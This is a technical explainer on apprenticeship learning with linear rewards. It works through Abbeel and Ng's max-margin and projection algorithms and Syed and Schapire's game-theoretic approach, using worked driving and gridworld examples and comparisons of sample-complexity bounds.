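# Apprenticeship learning with a known transition model and unknown linear rewards: the algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, their sample complexity and their computing cost

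## The problem: known dynamics, known features, unknown weights

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by watching an expert, without receiving any score for its own behavior. In the form discussed here, the learner, or apprentice, is told how its surroundings respond to each action and which properties of a situation matter, but not how much each property matters relative to the others. It has to do nearly as well as the expert, whatever the true priorities are.

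In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) posed the problem this way and proved that two closely related algorithms solve it. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) recast it as a game and reduced the computation needed.

The standard example is driving. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver on a highway trades off: keeping a safe following distance, staying clear of the curb and of pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. The hard part is giving each item a weight, and Abbeel and Ng admit that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify the weights. In *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), Jordan Alexander makes the same point by asking exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. In practice,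 engineers guess the weights, watch the resulting behavior, and adjust. If they reward speed and penalize collisions but forget to penalize leaving the road, the highest-reward behavior may be to drive on the grass to overtake other cars.

### Driving as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model for choices made in sequence. It has a set of states and a set of actions. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the states describe where the cars are and how fast they move. Of the five actions, three steer into one of the lanes and two take the car off the road on the left or the right. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, since other drivers are not fully predictable. A starting distribution gives the probability that a run begins in each state. The MDP also has a reward R(s), which measures how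 good it is to be in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected total reward along a run, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ].

Discounting keeps this infinite sum finite and makes early steps count for more. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general the sum is 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that contribute substantially to the total.

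Given all of these pieces, standard methods can compute a policy of highest value. A planning call is one such computation for a single fixed reward. The apprentice has every piece except the reward.

### A linear reward with a fixed budget of weight

The missing reward is not completely unknown. Abbeel and Ng assume k features φ₁, …, φₖ, each assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every state: whether the car is touching another car, whether it is in the right lane, and so on. The true reward is a weighted sum of them,

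R*(s) = w*·φ(s) = w*₁φ₁(s) + … + w*ₖφₖ(s).

The apprentice can compute φ(s) for any state but has no access to w*. A weight may be negative, as it presumably is for collisions. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 (‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1), which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

Without the cap on the weights, a guarantee such as "within 0.1 of the expert" would be meaningless, because multiplying all the weights by 1,000 makes every shortfall 1,000 times larger but leaves every preference between policies unchanged. For this reason, Brown and Niekum (2017) fix the sum of absolute weights at exactly 1 in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

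Even people who write the reward themselves do not always settle on one set of weights. *QuickLAP* (2025), a study of simulated semi-autonomous driving, lists the weights its researchers chose as the correct ones. In the scenarios with the most obstacles, they are 5 for speed, 2.5 for lane keeping, 20 for staying on the road, 40 for traffic cones, 50 for other cars and 3 for puddles. Dividing all six by their total, 120.5, brings them within the cap and changes no decision. In a simpler scenario with only cones and a puddle, the weight on cones is 20 while the weight on speed is still 5, so the ratio between them falls from 8 to 4.

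Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be any functions of the state, including nonlinear ones. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, a linear form can represent every possible reward. However, this makes k, the number of features, large, and the bounds on both demonstrations and computing depend on k. Linear rewards with a modest number of features remain in everyday use. For example, *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) scores candidate motions by a weighted sum of features and fits the weights to what human drivers did.

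### Feature expectations

Linearity pays off when one computes the value of a policy. Because the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the expectation:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w*·φ(sₜ) ] = w*·E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w*·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] holds the policy's feature expectations, one number per feature. The name is somewhat misleading, as Syed and Schapire note, because each entry is an expected discounted total over the whole run, not an average feature value, and can be as large as 1/(1−γ).

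These k numbers and the reward weights determine a policy's value. Take γ = 0.9 and three features, for being in the right lane, touching another car and driving fast. Suppose a policy has μ = (8, 0.3, 6). If the true weights are (0.2, −0.6, 0.2), its value is 1.6 − 0.18 + 1.2 = 2.62. If they are (0.1, −0.8, 0.1), we can use the same μ to calculate a value of 1.16 without rerunning the policy.

The expert also has feature expectations, μ_E, which give a readable summary of a driving style. For a two-minute demonstration of considerate driving, Abbeel and Ng report 0 for collisions, 0.13 for the left lane, 0.20 for the middle lane, 0.60 for the right lane and 0.07 for driving off the road on the right. A feature that is always present would score 1.

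### Mixed policies and the set they fill

An apprentice that wants to reproduce such a profile may find that none of its simple policies does so. It can then combine several. A mixed policy picks one policy at random before the run starts and follows that policy throughout. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are

λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂),

since a fraction λ of the runs behave like π₁ and the rest like π₂. As λ goes from 0 to 1 this point travels along the straight segment between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂). A set that contains the whole segment between any two of its points is convex, so the feature expectations of all mixed policies form a convex set.

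*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes this set as a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

A small example makes the set visible, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. A vehicle begins in a start state where both of its two features are 0. It chooses one of three destinations, A, B or C, and stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.5. The features at the destinations are

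- A: (1, 0)
- B: (0, 1)
- C: (0.6, 0.6)

The start state contributes nothing. From step 1 onward the vehicle collects the destination's features with discounts 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which sum to 1. The feature expectations of "go to A" are therefore A's own features, (1, 0), and the same rule holds for B and C. Mixing the three policies gives every point of the triangle with those corners. The expert flips a fair coin between A and B and never goes to C, so μ_E = (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of one side of the triangle. The apprentice does not know the weights of the two features.

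A mixed policy picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Zahavy and colleagues restate a 2008 theorem of Syed, Bowling and Schapire that converts any mixed policy into an ordinary randomized one with the same feature expectations. The construction uses the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. It averages the occupancy measures of the policies in the mix. In each state, the new policy then takes each action with probability proportional to its averaged count.

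### Why matching the expert's features is enough

Suppose the apprentice finds a policy π, mixed or not, whose feature expectations are close to μ_E. The difference in value between the two is

V(π) − V(π_E) = w*·(μ(π) − μ_E).

The first factor is unknown but bounded in size, and the second does not depend on the reward. An inequality that bounds the inner product of two vectors by their norms therefore bounds the loss for every allowed w* at once.

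Abbeel and Ng use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |x·y| ≤ ‖x‖₂‖y‖₂, where ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. If the Euclidean distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1·ε.

The last step requires ‖w*‖₂ ≤ 1, which holds because the absolute values of the entries of w* sum to at most 1, and a vector's Euclidean length never exceeds that sum.

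Hölder's inequality gives a second bound: |x·y| ≤ ‖x‖₁‖y‖∞, where ‖y‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of y. Since ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1, the apprentice's value is within ε of the expert's if each of its feature expectations is within ε of the expert's. Syed and Schapire measure the error of estimated feature expectations in the same norm, ‖·‖∞. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses Hölder's inequality to bound the effect of estimating the expert's totals from a finite sample.

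The second bound is never worse than the first, since the largest entry of a vector cannot exceed its length. Brown and Niekum show that the second bound is also exact. With a total weight of 1, the loss is greatest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest gap, and the loss then equals that gap.

In the three-destination example, a policy that always goes to C has feature expectations that differ from the expert's by 0.1 in each coordinate. Cauchy-Schwarz limits the difference in value to √0.02, about 0.141, while Hölder limits it to 0.1. With k features and equal gaps in all of them, the two bounds differ by a factor of √k, which is 8 for the 64 features in one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments. This factor affects the number of demonstrations a proof requires.

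Which inequality applies depends on the assumption about the weights, which varies between authors. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) assumes only ‖w*‖₂ ≤ 1. This looser assumption allows the weights (0.707, 0.707), although they sum to 1.414. With these weights, the policy that goes to C differs from the expert by 0.141, which violates the coordinate-wise bound of 0.1 but satisfies the Cauchy-Schwarz bound.

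The expert need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximize the reward, and the inequality would hold even if the expert were not. But the bound also limits how much better than the expert the apprentice can do, so an apprentice that matches a poor driver drives poorly. Syed and Schapire's game is designed to remove that upper limit.

Brown and Niekum correctly object that the worst-case weights may be very implausible given what the expert did, in which case the bound is far too pessimistic. Their method gives tighter bounds by working out which rewards are likely. This requires a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward, which the matching argument does not need. Their model assumes that better actions are exponentially more probable.

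### Why not infer the reward itself?

Another approach is to infer w* from the expert's behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then plan with it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the obstacle, which they call degeneracy. A large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy has value 0 and is optimal. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any behavior.

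Excluding the zero reward and fixing the scale does little to narrow down the weights. If the expert in the example always went to A instead of flipping a coin, that choice would be optimal under the weights (1, 0). It would also be optimal under (0.7, 0.3), where A is worth 0.7, C 0.6 and B 0.3, and under (0.5, −0.5), where they are worth 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The second feature could therefore be worthless, desirable or harmful, and observing more trips to A would not show which.

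More data does not solve this problem in general either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward, and they credit Russell with this observation in 1998. Recent work, such as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), calls the set of rewards consistent with an expert the feasible set. To choose one reward from this set, researchers have to add a criterion of their own. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still needs such a criterion, and picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

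Abbeel and Ng avoid the difficulty by not requiring their algorithms to recover w*. The algorithms generate weights, but the guarantee concerns only the feature expectations of the resulting policy, and it holds even if those weights are very different from w*.

### Demonstrations and planning calls

Matching has two costs, and they fall on different parties. The first is the expert's time. The apprentice cannot compute μ_E, because it does not know the expert's policy, so it estimates the vector from m demonstrations. For each recorded run it adds up the discounted features, and then it averages over the runs:

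μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where i numbers the runs. These k averages are all that the apprentice takes from the expert. It does not use the demonstrations to learn how traffic behaves, since the transition model already covers that. Abbeel and Ng say that their experiments mainly ask how many times an expert must demonstrate a task, and they leave the learning of transitions out of the count.

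The second problem is computational. The apprentice knows the target μ̂_E but not which policy reaches it, and there are too many policies to try them all. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems, a 128 by 128 grid with four moves, has 4^16,384 of them, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

Given trial weights w, a planning call returns a policy that maximizes w·μ(π). This policy's feature expectations are a corner of the polytope farthest in the direction w, so the algorithms can find such a corner without listing them all. In each iteration, they choose w, plan for it, compute the resulting policy's feature expectations, and use these to choose the next w. Syed and Schapire identify planning and computing feature expectations as the computationally demanding steps in each iteration of both their algorithm and Abbeel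 and Ng's. The number of iterations, and therefore of planning calls, is T.

A small number of demonstrations, m, does not imply a small number of iterations, T. For each driving style in their simulator, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration and ran 30 iterations, solving a complete driving problem for a new set of weights in each.

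## How many demonstrations are enough

The estimate μ̂_E averages discounted feature totals over m recorded runs, and it has two sources of error. Each recording ends, whereas the true totals cover infinitely many steps, and the m runs are only a sample of those the expert and its environment could produce. Slightly longer recordings make the first error negligible, so the number of demonstrations the apprentice needs depends on the sampling error.

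### Runs of finite length

If each recording contains only H steps and the features lie between 0 and 1, the missing steps could have added at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1−γ) to any total. Syed and Schapire keep this truncation error below a chosen ε_H by recording

H ≥ (1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε_H(1−γ)))

steps, and Abbeel and Ng give nearly the same length. With γ = 0.99, where a total can reach 100, an error of 1 requires about 460 steps. An error of 0.01 requires about 920, so doubling the length makes the error a hundred times smaller.

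Random stopping removes the truncation error. In the version that Zahavy and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford, a run ends with probability 1−γ after every step. A run then reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the undiscounted sum of its features has the right expectation. At γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average. But an occasional very long run produces a very large sum, and the standard proof needs a fixed limit on each run's total. Counting only the features of the state where the run stops, multiplied by 1/(1−γ), restores that limit and keeps the expectation correct.

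### Abbeel and Ng's bound, and where the factor k comes from

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to be from its expectation, provided that each quantity lies in a known range. A single feature's total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so multiplying it by 1−γ puts it between 0 and 1. If μᵢ is the expert's true total for feature i and μ̂ᵢ the average over m runs, the inequality gives

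P( (1−γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ ) ≤ 2·exp(−2τ²m).

The apprentice needs all k estimates to be good at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is known as the union bound. The chance that some feature is off by more than τ is therefore at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m). Let η = τ/(1−γ) be the error in the total itself. Setting the failure probability to δ and solving for m gives

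m ≥ 1/(2(η(1−γ))²) · ln(2k/δ).

With this many demonstrations, every feature's estimate is within η of its true value with probability at least 1−δ. So far k appears only inside the logarithm.

Abbeel and Ng measure error by Euclidean distance, however. If each of k coordinates is off by η, the distance is √k·η. They divide the permitted error ε into two halves, one for sampling and one for the gap that their algorithm may leave between the apprentice and the estimate. The sampling half requires √k·η ≤ ε/2, so η = ε/(2√k). Substituting this value gives their bound:

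m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The formula squares η, which turns √k into k. The factor k therefore comes entirely from converting the largest coordinate error into a Euclidean distance. Together, the two halves put the apprentice's feature expectations within ε of the expert's, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the loss by ε for every allowed reward.

### Syed and Schapire's bound

Syed and Schapire skip the conversion. Their weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so by Hölder's inequality it is enough to keep every coordinate within a tolerance ε'. More features still increase the chance that one of the estimates is bad, but that effect enters through the union bound and stays inside the logarithm:

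m ≥ 2/(ε'(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The constant is 2, rather than the 1/2 in the general formula above, because they allow features between −1 and 1. This doubles the range of each total, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many runs.

The tolerance ε' is at most ε/3 because three errors, each up to ε', add up. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) gives the full proof. The apprentice seeks the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert, and that advantage is the game value v*. Two of the errors come from sampling, because the algorithm compares policies with the estimate μ̂_E instead of μ_E. This can make the best guaranteed advantage look smaller than it is, and can overstate the advantage of the policy the algorithm finds. The third is optimization error, because the algorithm stops within ε' of the best value measured against the estimate.

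Other errors are subtracted from ε before it is divided by three, and the truncation error is subtracted twice. Allowing a truncation error of 5% of ε therefore lowers ε' from ε/3 to 0.3ε and raises the required number of demonstrations by about 23%.

Syed applies Hoeffding's inequality to discounted feature totals between 0 and 1/(1−γ) but uses the constant for a range twice as wide, so for features between 0 and 1, a quarter of the stated number of demonstrations is enough.

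### Does the saving carry over to the projection algorithm?

The projection algorithm, the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two methods, looks for the mixed policy whose feature expectations are closest to μ̂_E in Euclidean distance. Syed and Schapire believe their smaller demonstration count also applies to it, citing a personal communication from Abbeel. Syed repeats that the analysis carries over "with only minor changes" but does not write them out.

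If some policy attains the estimate exactly, the claim follows in two lines. After enough iterations the Euclidean distance between the apprentice and μ̂_E is at most ε/2, so no coordinate differs by more than ε/2. Sampling adds at most another ε/2 per coordinate, and Hölder's inequality bounds the loss by ε. With features between 0 and 1, the requirement is

m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

which is Abbeel and Ng's bound without the factor k.

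In the three-destination example, the estimate is always attainable. If the expert chooses A in six of ten runs, μ̂_E is (0.6, 0.4), and a policy that goes to A with probability 0.6 has those feature expectations. Chance events that no policy controls can make the estimate unattainable. Zahavy and colleagues note that an expert who is optimal for some reward has feature expectations on the boundary of the polytope, where a small sampling error can push the estimate outside. Abbeel and Ng's printed proof fully covers only attainable estimates. For the others, they refer to a longer version that proves convergence to a small ball around the estimate.

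When no policy can attain the estimates, the factor √k can return. Suppose there are 64 features and each run is equally likely to take place by day or by night. Daylight adds 0.5 to the discounted total of every feature. The vehicle then either stays put or makes a trip. A trip adds 0.5 to the first feature's total and 0.5/9, about 0.056, to each of the other 63. The expert makes the trip half of the time.

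In the recorded sample, 60% of the runs are by day, and the expert makes the trip in exactly half of them. All 64 estimates are then 0.05 too high. No policy can raise all the totals equally, because a policy controls only how often the vehicle makes the trip. Making the trip 95% of the time brings the totals closest to the estimates in Euclidean distance. This halves the gap in 63 features but overshoots in the first, whose expected total is now 0.225 above the expert's. If the true reward is −1 times the first feature, the apprentice does 0.225 worse than the expert, although each estimate was off by only 0.05.

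The error has grown by a factor of 4.5, which is the worst possible for 64 features. Let d be the difference between the apprentice's feature expectations and the expert's when the apprentice is at the attainable point nearest to μ̂_E. Because the expert's own point lies in the same convex set, the geometry of nearest points gives ‖d‖₂² ≤ η‖d‖₁. Completing the square in each coordinate yields

|dᵢ| ≤ η(1+√k)/2.

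The example reaches this limit, and a version of it exists for every k. So if the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of k, the projection algorithm can fail once k is large enough. Syed and Schapire's remark holds for attainable estimates but not in general.

Abbeel and Ng's original bound still holds, because moving to the nearest point of a convex set that contains μ_E never increases the Euclidean distance to μ_E. Minimizing the largest gap instead of the Euclidean distance also avoids the problem, and the error is then at most twice the sampling error. In the example, the vehicle would make the trip 68% of the time, with an error of 0.09 in the first feature.

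### The bounds in numbers

With k = 64 features, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, ln(2k/δ) is about 7.85 and the largest possible total is 100. An error of ε = 10 is a tenth of that maximum, so ε(1−γ) = 0.1. The table also shows ε = 0.1.

| Demonstrations that are enough | ε = 10 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 100,452 | 1.0 billion |
| Projection algorithm, any estimate, using the factor (1+√k)/2 | 31,784 | 318 million |
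| Syed and Schapire, ε' = ε/3 | 14,126 | 141 million |
| Projection algorithm, attainable estimate | 1,570 | 15.7 million |

Syed and Schapire's formula also gives 1,570 if ε' equals ε. This is the tightest split of the error, in which a single sampling error uses the whole allowance, leaving none for optimization.

The right-hand column is 10,000 times the left because m grows with the square of 1/(ε(1−γ)). An ε of 0.1 out of a possible 100 is a strict accuracy of one part in a thousand, so a stated ε means little without the discount factor.

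Doubling the number of features from 64 to 128 raises Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations by 9% and more than doubles Abbeel and Ng's. With ε' = ε/3, Syed and Schapire's formula has a factor of 18 where Abbeel and Ng's has 2k, so Syed and Schapire's bound is smaller only when there are more than nine features.

Neither bound contains the number of states or actions, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the k totals of a run, however many states the run could pass through. Bounds for methods that use the expert's individual actions can depend on both numbers. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes a learner that chooses its queries to the expert. It bounds the expected number of demonstrations by the learner's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, divided by the least information that a query yields.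 This entropy can be as large as log(3)·|S||A|(|A|−1). For a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, the product |S||A|(|A|−1) is 196,608.

The bound on the number of samples does not depend on the horizon if the goal is the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. For that case, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* that (18/ε²)·log(2k/δ) samples are enough. This is Syed and Schapire's bound with ε' = ε/3 and without the factor 1−γ.

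Each sample, though, is a state drawn from the expert's long-run distribution rather than an ordinary demonstration. To draw one without bias, the method simulates the expert from every state in parallel until all the simulations have merged. The work per sample grows with the number of states and with the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. The paper concedes that this may be tedious for the expert.

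### The gridworld experiment

All these bounds give a number of demonstrations that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Abbeel and Ng measured the difference on their 128 by 128 grid. They divided it into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave each region a feature that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. Each move had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random move. Each region had a 10% chance of getting a random positive weight, and the weights summed to 1. Runs started in a random cell, γ was 0.99, and the expert followed an optimal policy.

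They compared the apprentice with three simpler learners:

- One copied the expert's action in every cell where it had seen the expert, and acted at random elsewhere.
- One chose actions in each region with the frequencies that the expert had shown there.
- One always took the expert's most frequent action in the region.

On average over 20 grids, the apprentice came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two learners with one rule per region did better than the copying learner when there were few demonstrations, but they never matched the expert because a single rule for a region's 256 cells is too crude. When Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had nonzero weights, the apprentice needed even fewer demonstrations. Their bound on the number of demonstrations also falls, from 100,452 with 64 features to 6,577 with six,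 at ε = 10.

Abbeel and Ng's scoring somewhat favored their algorithm. They reported the value of the best policy in the set it returned, and finding that policy requires the true reward or a human judge. Their theorem covers the mixed policy, which can be found without either. The expert was also optimal, and few regions had any reward. Still, these advantages probably don't explain the whole gap between a handful of demonstrations and 100,000.

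Part of the gap comes from the proof, which treats each of the 64 totals as if it could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and then assumes that all 64 are wrong by the same amount. On this grid exactly one feature is active in each cell, so the 64 totals of a run always sum to 100 and the vector of totals has length at most 100. The expected squared distance between the average of m runs and the true expected totals is therefore at most 100²/m, whatever the number of regions.

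By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds a level a with probability at most its expectation divided by a. Applied to this squared distance, the inequality shows that 8,000 demonstrations keep the Euclidean error below 5 with probability 95%. The general bound requires 100,452 demonstrations for the same guarantee. The factor k is unnecessary here, but 8,000 is still far more than a few.

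### Measured comparisons with later bounds

Brown and Niekum measured how loose Syed and Schapire's bound is. They ran the projection algorithm on optimal demonstrations in 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9, then used the bound to calculate the maximum loss guaranteed after a given number of demonstrations. This was 142.59 after one demonstration, 63.77 after five and 47.53 after nine. With rewards between −1 and 1 and an effective horizon of 10, no policy can lose more than 20, so all three guarantees are uninformative. The guaranteed maximum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations and falls below 20 only after about 50.

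Brown and Niekum's method samples rewards that would make the observed actions likely and computes the apprentice's loss under each. It then reports an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the 95th percentile of the loss. The reported bound was 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of the trials. Under Syed and Schapire's bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.94 takes 23,146 demonstrations. Brown and Niekum conclude that the older bounds are too loose to be useful in practice.

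Like sampling error, the worst-case choice of weights makes the bound loose. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the learner one collision-free demonstration that changed lanes at random, and asked it to rank three policies. One drove safely in the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The bound based on the largest gap in feature totals was 5.51 for the safe policy, 1.93 for the careless one and 4.11 for the aggressive one, so it ranked the safe policy last. Lane features are active far more often than the collision feature, so lane choice outweighed the crashes. The method that considers only likely rewards ranked the three correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44.

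In a later comparison, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) report even larger numbers. For a loss threshold of 0.1, they list 1,624,056 demonstrations for Abbeel and Ng's bound and 3,654,126 for Syed and Schapire's. Abbeel and Ng's bound is smaller here because the paper's grids have only four features. In a 5 by 5 grid, the paper's own method brought its bound on the loss close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each a single correct action in one state.

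The contrast is smaller than the counts in the millions suggest. Trinh and colleagues define their threshold as a fraction of the difference in value between an optimal policy and a random one, but their figures for the older bounds are exactly what the formulas give for an error of 0.1 in raw reward, with four features and γ = 0.95. If the difference between the optimal and the random policy were 5, a threshold of 0.1 would correspond to ε = 0.5, and both counts would be 25 times smaller, though still in the tens of thousands or more.

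The newer bounds also give a weaker guarantee, since they leave out unlikely rewards and depend on a model of how the expert chooses actions. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time but set the model for a nearly perfect expert, the bounds were often below the true loss. A more cautious setting corrected this but made the bounds looser.

Trinh and colleagues found their stopping rule fairly robust to such mistakes. It was right about whether the robot had seen enough in over 95% of cases, as long as no more than about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. They also tried it with 11 people, who gave a suboptimal action 14% of the time in a gridworld and 8% in a driving task. The rule was satisfied after people had given demonstrations in 22% of the gridworld's states and 25% of the driving task's. This was less than half of what the rule had required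 with randomly chosen demonstrations, and the researchers attribute the difference to people picking informative examples.

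## Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms: maximum margin and projection

The apprentice must find a policy, or a mix of policies, whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. In the formulas below, μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations, either exact or estimated from the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for this problem. Both collect one policy per planning call, and they differ only in how they choose the reward weights for the next call.

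### Guessing the weights and testing the guess

The maximum-margin algorithm runs in a loop:

1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, that give the expert the largest possible lead over the best policy found so far. This lead is the margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan for the reward w·φ and add the resulting policy to the collection.
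5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

The weights w chosen in step 2 are a guess at what the expert wants. They give the expert the largest lead over the policies found so far. Planning then finds the best policy for w, which scores at least as well as the expert under w because the expert's own policy is among those the planner can choose. Once this new policy joins the collection, the expert no longer leads under w, so the next guess has to be different. The loop ends when no weights leave the expert more than ε ahead of every policy in the collection.

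Written as an optimization problem, step 2 is

maximize t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

Ng and Russell had used a similar step that a linear program could solve. In step 2, the limit on the length of w involves squares, so the apprentice needs a quadratic program solver. A solver for support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two groups of points by the plane with the widest gap on either side, also works. Abbeel and Ng point out that step 2 is the same problem, with the expert's feature expectations alone in one group and those of the policies found so far in the other. The weights w are the unit vector perpendicular to the separating plane.

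The stopping rule works because the margin is also a distance. Let μ be the feature expectations of any mix of the policies found so far. A mix cannot score higher than its best member, so the expert's lead over the best single policy is at most its lead over the mix. The lead over the mix is w·(μ_E − μ), which is at most ‖μ_E − μ‖₂ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The margin therefore cannot exceed the distance from μ_E to the nearest mix.

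The weights that point from the nearest mix toward μ_E reach this limit. No policy in the collection lies farther in that direction than the nearest mix, because adding a little of such a policy would bring the mix closer to μ_E. So if the margin is at most ε, some mix of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of μ_E, as the guarantee on value requires.

### The projection update

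The projection algorithm needs no quadratic program to choose its weights. It keeps track of a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of one particular mix, which is π₀ alone at the start. The next weights are w = μ_E − μ̄. If planning for them gives a policy with feature expectations μ_new, the algorithm moves μ̄ to the point nearest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ_new:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ_new − μ̄), where λ = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂².

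The algorithm stops when the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is at most ε. If μ_E is attainable, λ lies between 0 and 1, and the new point again corresponds to a mixed policy, which follows the new policy with probability λ and the old mix otherwise. When μ_E is estimated, λ can exceed 1, so Zahavy and colleagues cap it at 1.

Both algorithms make the same first two planning calls if they start from the same policy and break ties in the same way. With two policies in the collection, the nearest mix is the nearest point on the segment between them, and the projection formula gives the same point. After that, maximum margin can change all the mixing probabilities, while projection can only shrink the earlier ones by the same factor to make room for the newest policy.

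### The three destinations again

That restriction can be a serious drawback, as the vehicle with three destinations shows. A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (0.6, 0.6) and the expert at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose π₀ goes to C.

The distance to the expert is 0.141, and the projection algorithm plans for the weights (−0.1, −0.1). Maximum margin scales these weights to length 1, which does not change any decision. Under these weights, A and B are each worth −0.1, and C is worth −0.12. If the planner breaks the tie in favor of A, then λ = 0.02/0.52 ≈ 0.038, and the mix moves to (0.615, 0.577), at distance 0.139 from the expert.

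The next weights are (−0.115, −0.077), under which B is best. This time λ is 0.069, the mix moves to (0.573, 0.606), and the distance is 0.129. After two planning calls, the projection algorithm's mix still goes to C in 90% of runs, although the expert never goes there.

Maximum margin has made the same two calls and has the same three policies. The expert lies on the segment between A and B, so the margin is now 0. The algorithm stops with an equal mix of A and B and does not use C.

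The projection algorithm keeps alternating between A and B. Each step reduces C's share but never removes it. By the formula, the algorithm needs about 1,240 planning calls to bring the distance down to 0.01.

### A set of policies or a single mix

Both algorithms return the whole collection of policies, and Abbeel and Ng describe two ways to use it. One is to let a person inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. At least one policy has a value no more than ε below the expert's, because a mix of the policies is within ε of the expert and the value of a mix is a weighted average of its members' values. Which policy this is depends on the true weights, so a person has to choose. In the example, someone who cares only about the first feature would pick A, which has a value of 1, compared with 0.5 for the expert.

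The alternative, which needs no human judgment, is to solve one more quadratic program to find the mix of collected policies whose feature expectations are closest to the target. The guarantee on value applies to this mixed policy.

The final quadratic program would also have corrected the projection algorithm's result in the example. After two planning calls the algorithm had already found A and B, and only its running mix was poor. Zahavy and colleagues add a line that updates the mixing probabilities at every step, which makes the final program unnecessary. Skipping the program is a doubtful saving when planning takes a lot of computation, because the running mix can be much worse than the best mix of the same policies.

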